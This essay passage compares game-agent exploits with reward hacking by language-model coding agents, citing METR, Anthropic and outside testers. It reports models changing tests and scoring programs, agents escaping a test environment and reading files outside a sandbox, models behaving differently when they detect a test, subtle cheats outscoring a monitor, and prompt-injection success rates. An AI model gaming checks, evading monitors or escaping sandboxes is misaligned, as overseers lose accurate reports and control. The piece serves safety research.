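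Some of the planted bugs would be very hard to describe in a reward, such as a quest log that spoils a twist or an essential item that drops 0.5% of the time instead of 50%. A language model can report these because it has some idea of what a quest should be like. The hockey agents lacked this knowledge, but they practised enough to find tricks that depend on exact movement and timing, so the two kinds of tester are likely to find different faults.

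Testing this way can be cheap. In separate tests, a smaller model typically finished the main quest for $0.69. But the researchers made the player invincible and skipped the fights, so those tests provide no evidence about finding exploits in combat. The game was also small and built to work well with language models.

After a successful playthrough, another model can turn Buddy's actions into a script that repeats them without a language model. One such script finishes the whole game in 7.6 minutes, so developers could run it after every update. It checks whether a player can still complete the game, but it wouldn't detect a new exploit that made the game easier.

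## Which of these examples apply to AI outside games?

Coding agents are language models that often work over many steps. AI companies train them much as a studio trains a playtesting agent, with a crude reward and a wide choice of actions, but then sell them to customers. The research cases may predict how coding agents behave better than they predict how game opponents behave, because the conditions that studios remove are still present for coding agents.

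| Condition | Guard in a commercial game | Coding agent in training |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Usually none, because developers write the rules | Automatic tests of the agent's work |
| Actions | A few moves within the game | Much of what a programmer could do on the same machine |
| Value of more success | Falls once players lose too often | Keeps rising |
| Checking | People play against it | Mostly programs and other models, with people reading a sample |

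Unlike a game opponent, a coding agent doesn't need to fail often to please customers, so the company has no reason to stop training it to score higher. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) argues that reward hacking grows as companies do more reinforcement learning. Almost no reward describes a complex task perfectly, and a stronger learner with more possible actions finds more of the gaps.

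If three tests check a program that sorts lists, a program that only stores the three answers will pass. Other tests check for features the instructions never mention. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* reports that OpenAI found this problem in 18.8% of the tasks it audited from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tasks. An agent trained on such tasks could earn reward only by guessing the missing requirement or getting around the test.

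An AI's freedom to act also matters. The *CoastRunners* boat could not leave its game. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test broke out of a controlled test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

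### What METR found in 2025

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, described an early series of cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR gave models two sets of tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench, covering software development and AI research. It had already tried the tasks on people and models to make the scoring hard to cheat. Some models still got high scores by changing the tests, altering the scoring program or finding the answer used to check their work.

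An early version of OpenAI's o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of its HCAST runs. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, which implies a rate of at least 30%, and o3 did it in every run of one task. METR suggests the rate was higher on RE-Bench because o3 could read the whole scoring program, although those tasks may also have been harder.

METR looked for cheating by inspecting unusually high scores and, on HCAST, by having a separate model flag suspicious runs for people to review. When METR tried both methods on another model's runs, they agreed on two cases, but each missed at least one that the other caught. The true rates of cheating may therefore be higher.

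People who did the same tasks could earn money for high scores, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated the way the models did. The participants had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few did so. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* describes separate tests on five models, in which o3 again cheated most, often after being told not to.

METR's tests gave o3 no reward, so METR thinks the model learned to cheat during training and carried the behaviour into the tests. The CoinRun agents similarly kept running to the right after the coin had moved.

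### Why the rates in 2026 differ so much

Developers can count how often their own models cheat. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) does this for Claude Mythos 5.1, which shares its weights with the more widely available Claude Fable 5.1.

Outside testers have also published cheating rates. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which the security firm Gray Swan ran models through 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives early results from an unfinished benchmark that tempts models to cheat.

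| What the testers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Cheating that earned reward in coding tasks during training | About 0.06% for Mythos 5.1, 0.12–0.44% for earlier Claude models |
| Attempts to cheat in training tasks that recent Claude models shared | Roughly 20–28%, with Mythos 5.1 lowest |
| Reward hacking in computer-use tasks unlike those in training | Around 15% for Mythos 5.1 |
| Gray Swan's scenarios | 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash |
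| The unfinished benchmark | About 10% for Fable 5.2, about 30% for Opus 5.5 |

Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tied in Gray Swan's test but differed threefold in the other, so a rate describes a model and a test together. Gray Swan's wide range also shows that reward hacking is not equally common in all current models. (Gray Swan is not a complete outsider, since Anthropic uses its tools to test Claude.)

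Even the smallest rate in the table, 0.06%, matters. Cheating that earns no reward should teach a model little, but at that rate, a million training episodes would still include 600 that rewarded cheating.

Anthropic also found a clear case of cheating that spread from training to new tasks. A small fraction of its computer-use training tasks began at a login screen without giving the model a password, and training rewarded guessing one. When Anthropic built new tasks with the same obstacle, every Claude model it tested guessed at login details every time.

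These figures cover work that a program can check. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that models also try to appear successful, and that they often seem to barely try on writing and conceptual work. It reports that Claude models were worse in use than their system cards had suggested. This is one researcher's impression, but nobody has reliably measured how often models behave this way on such work.

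### A parallel to KataGo's adversary

KataGo lost to programs that had trained only to beat it. Language models have a similar problem with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Anthropic's system card reports that 2.68% of the attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and 90.93% succeeded.

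The attacker practised on the same scenarios that Anthropic used to measure it, and Anthropic considers the test much harsher than real conditions. Extra filters reduced the stronger attacker's success rate to 18.21%. As with KataGo, however, a good result against one attacker was weak evidence of how the defence would do against the next.

### Does it matter that a language model can explain the rules?

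METR itself raises the main objection to comparing these models with game agents. The agent steering the boat had no general knowledge of races, so it could not have known that OpenAI wanted it to finish one, but language models can often describe what their users want. After o3 produced a plan to cheat on one task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, though, o3 reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted.

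The boat and o3 may therefore have done similar things for different reasons, since the boat lacked information about the task and o3 had it but cheated anyway. That would affect the remedy, because developers could only change what the boat learned from, but they can also give a language model instructions or teach it when a shortcut is acceptable.

But both agents had the same incentive. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to take a shortcut that earns reward, whether or not the model can explain what is wrong with it. A better understanding of the task might even help a model find the shortcut.

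*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* makes a related argument about more recent models. It describes Claude readily agreeing that users dislike a certain behaviour and then continuing it. The essay concludes that training has left a persistent habit rather than a goal that the model pursues flexibly. If so, the model's knowledge of what users want has little effect on what it does.

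Changing the instructions while keeping the task the same is one way to compare the two views. METR added four instructions to a task on which o3 often cheated, and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task as intended, made almost no difference. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. These results support the view that incentives matter most.

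Later models respond better to instructions not to cheat. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. For the older Opus 4.6, the same instruction reduced the rate only from 45.0% to 37.5%. Instructions can therefore help with these models, as they never could have with the boat, but a lot of cheating remains.

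The two views also lead to different predictions about what else a model learns when it cheats. Anthropic researchers reported in November 2025 that models that learned to hack rewards could, under some conditions, also show deception and actions resembling sabotage. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) examined this link in a training experiment. Misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what developers want, clearly rose when models began to hack their rewards, but did not rise in runs where the model never learned to.

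Some models in the experiment were then trained with prompts that described reward hacking as acceptable. They scored about as well on the tests of misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. An incentive alone can't explain this, because permitting a shortcut doesn't reduce the reward for taking it.

Training a model on invented documents saying that reward hacking was compatible with good behaviour did not have the same effect. The model expressed this view when questioned, and even in debates, but the misalignment still spread.

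The incentive seems to explain why models start to cheat, and the context in which they learn to cheat affects how they behave afterward. A clearer test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, with the flawed scoring corrected for only one copy, and then give both copies new tasks with new flaws. If incentives are the main cause, the copy trained with corrected scoring should cheat much less. If it cheats just as often, the main cause must be something else, perhaps what the model learned before this training.

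Anthropic has come close to running this experiment. It removed flawed computer-use tasks from its future training, but it also added tasks that discourage cheating. If its next models cheat less, either change could be the reason.

### Can a tester watch the whole task?

Sony AI discovered GT Sophy's ramming because expert players raced against it. AI companies also invite experts to test their models before release, but these experts see much less of what the models will do than the players saw of GT Sophy's driving. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days and tested it on five tasks to study how much it might speed up AI research. It did not try to assess the model's alignment.

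A tester can watch a race from start to finish, but AI work outside games can take much longer to check. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) mentions a customer who used the model to convert 680,000 lines of code in less than a day. Someone reading one line per second would need 189 hours to check it, or more than 23 eight-hour working days. They would also need to know the software well, since METR found that telling a clever solution from a cheat could require careful reading and knowledge of the task.

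Automated testers can do some of the testing, as they do in games, if they can find the loopholes the final model will find. Anthropic tested its computer-use tasks for loopholes before training Mythos 5.1, but later found that about half of them rewarded cheating or made it easy. The original testers were older, weaker models, and Anthropic had not rechecked old tasks when its testing improved. It has since found that weaker models catch more loopholes when given more computing time and better instructions.

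Language models may recognise a test and behave differently, a problem that Polyphony's players did not face with GT Sophy. In one environment designed to tempt models to cheat, peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

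Anthropic's own data also support this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested appeared to influence a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the influence made the model behave better or worse, so testers can't simply correct for it.

### Limits and frozen weights

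Studios can rule out actions that an opponent doesn't need, as Shūkai's developers did. AI companies run agents in a sandbox, which is meant to keep them away from the rest of a computer system, and require permission for risky steps. These limits work best when the job is narrow. Anthropic explains that a model blocked from one way of running code in a computer-use task may find another, because a realistic computer offers so many.

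The limits can also have flaws. In one of thousands of trials by an outside tester, Fable 5.1 read files outside its sandbox. The tester fixed the vulnerability, much as a game studio would patch a hole in a wall. A further search showed that the previous model had used the same vulnerability, which nobody had noticed at the time.

Companies can also penalise cheating during training, but only if they detect it. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task has a 30% chance of earning a reward of 1. A crude cheat always passes the tests, and a subtle one passes 80% of the time. The company adds a monitor that cancels the reward for any cheating it detects, which is 90% of crude cheats but only 10% of subtle ones.

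| Approach | Expected reward without the monitor | Expected reward with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Crude cheat | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Subtle cheat | 0.80 | 0.72 |

The monitor makes the crude cheat a bad choice, but the subtle cheat still earns more than twice the reward of honest work. Constrained reinforcement learning has the same weakness. METR warns that penalties of this kind may teach models to hide their cheating. It suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring program and repairing them, which would remove the reward for both kinds of cheat.

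Frozen policies are the easiest example to apply outside games, because AI companies already release most models with fixed weights. But customers keep giving a language model new tools, files and instructions that no tester has tried, whereas a frozen guard stays in one game. Companies also replace their models quickly. Anthropic published its system card for Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and peralice was describing the behaviour of Fable 5.2 by 11 November.

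A company can stop training a model if it doesn't like what the model is learning. According to *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, Anthropic stopped the reinforcement learning it considered most risky in 2026.
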